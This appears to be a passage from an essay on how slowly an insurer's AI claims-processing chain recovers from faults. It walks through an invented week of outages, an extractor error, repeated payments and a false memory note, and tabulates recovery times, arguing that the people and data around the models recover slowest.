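The study was observational and compared two groups of different patients, so something other than the AI may explain part of the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study also does not show how long doctors would need to regain the lost ability. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

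A skill lasts only while people practise and teach it, and the Mycenaean script disappeared with the palace clerks. An insurer that stops assessing claims by hand still has its manuals, but its experienced assessors forget, retire or move to other work. It can slow the loss by having staff decide some claims each week without seeing the models' answers. Those decisions would also be an independent check on the chain.

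### A bad week for the claims chain

The week in this example is invented, but each fault in it resembles one that researchers or companies have described. The insurer receives 60 claims an hour, day and night, and can process 100.

- **Monday:** Provider B has an outage for two hours.
- **Tuesday, 9 AM:** An update makes the extractor add a zero to the amount in 1% of claims, with no obvious pattern.
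- **Wednesday:** The payer crashes. Its software restores a checkpoint that is ten minutes old, and the payer repeats ten transfers.
- **Thursday:** The assessor stores its false note about the price of kitchens.
- **Friday, 9 AM:** A puzzled customer reports an overpayment. Provider A restores the earlier version of the extractor within ten minutes.

By Friday morning, 4,320 claims have passed through the faulty extractor and about 43 contain a false amount. The models are all working again, but the insurer has several other things to put right:

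| What the week damaged | What restores it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The summarising service | A restart at provider B, then clearing the backlog | Five hours in total |
| The extractor | A return to the earlier version | Ten minutes, after three days unnoticed |
| The list of correct amounts | Running all 4,320 claims again with the spare capacity of 40 an hour | Four and a half days, if the insurer kept the invoices |
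| The assessor's memory | Finding the note and everything derived from it | Days if somebody looks, otherwise no recovery |
| Money paid by mistake | Letters, refunds and disputes with customers | Weeks or months, and some of it never |
| Data for training the next extractor | Removing the false amounts before training, or training again | Hours before training, months afterwards |
| Staff who can assess claims by hand | Practice, teaching and hiring | Months or years |

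The objection holds only for the first two rows of the table. A stopped service or a faulty model version can return to normal faster than any institution, and a comparison with the slow recovery of Greece or the Maya would mislead an engineer who had only those problems. In the other rows, recovery depends on customers, employees, stored records and future training. According to *Resilience*, the slowest process governs how a whole system recovers. In the claims chain, that process now mostly involves the people and data around the models.

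The insurer's monitoring would record a two-hour outage on Monday and a ten-minute repair on Friday. A better measure of recovery is the time from the first wrong amount to the last correction, including refunds and corrections to any notes the assessor based on those amounts. For this week's errors, that could easily be several months.
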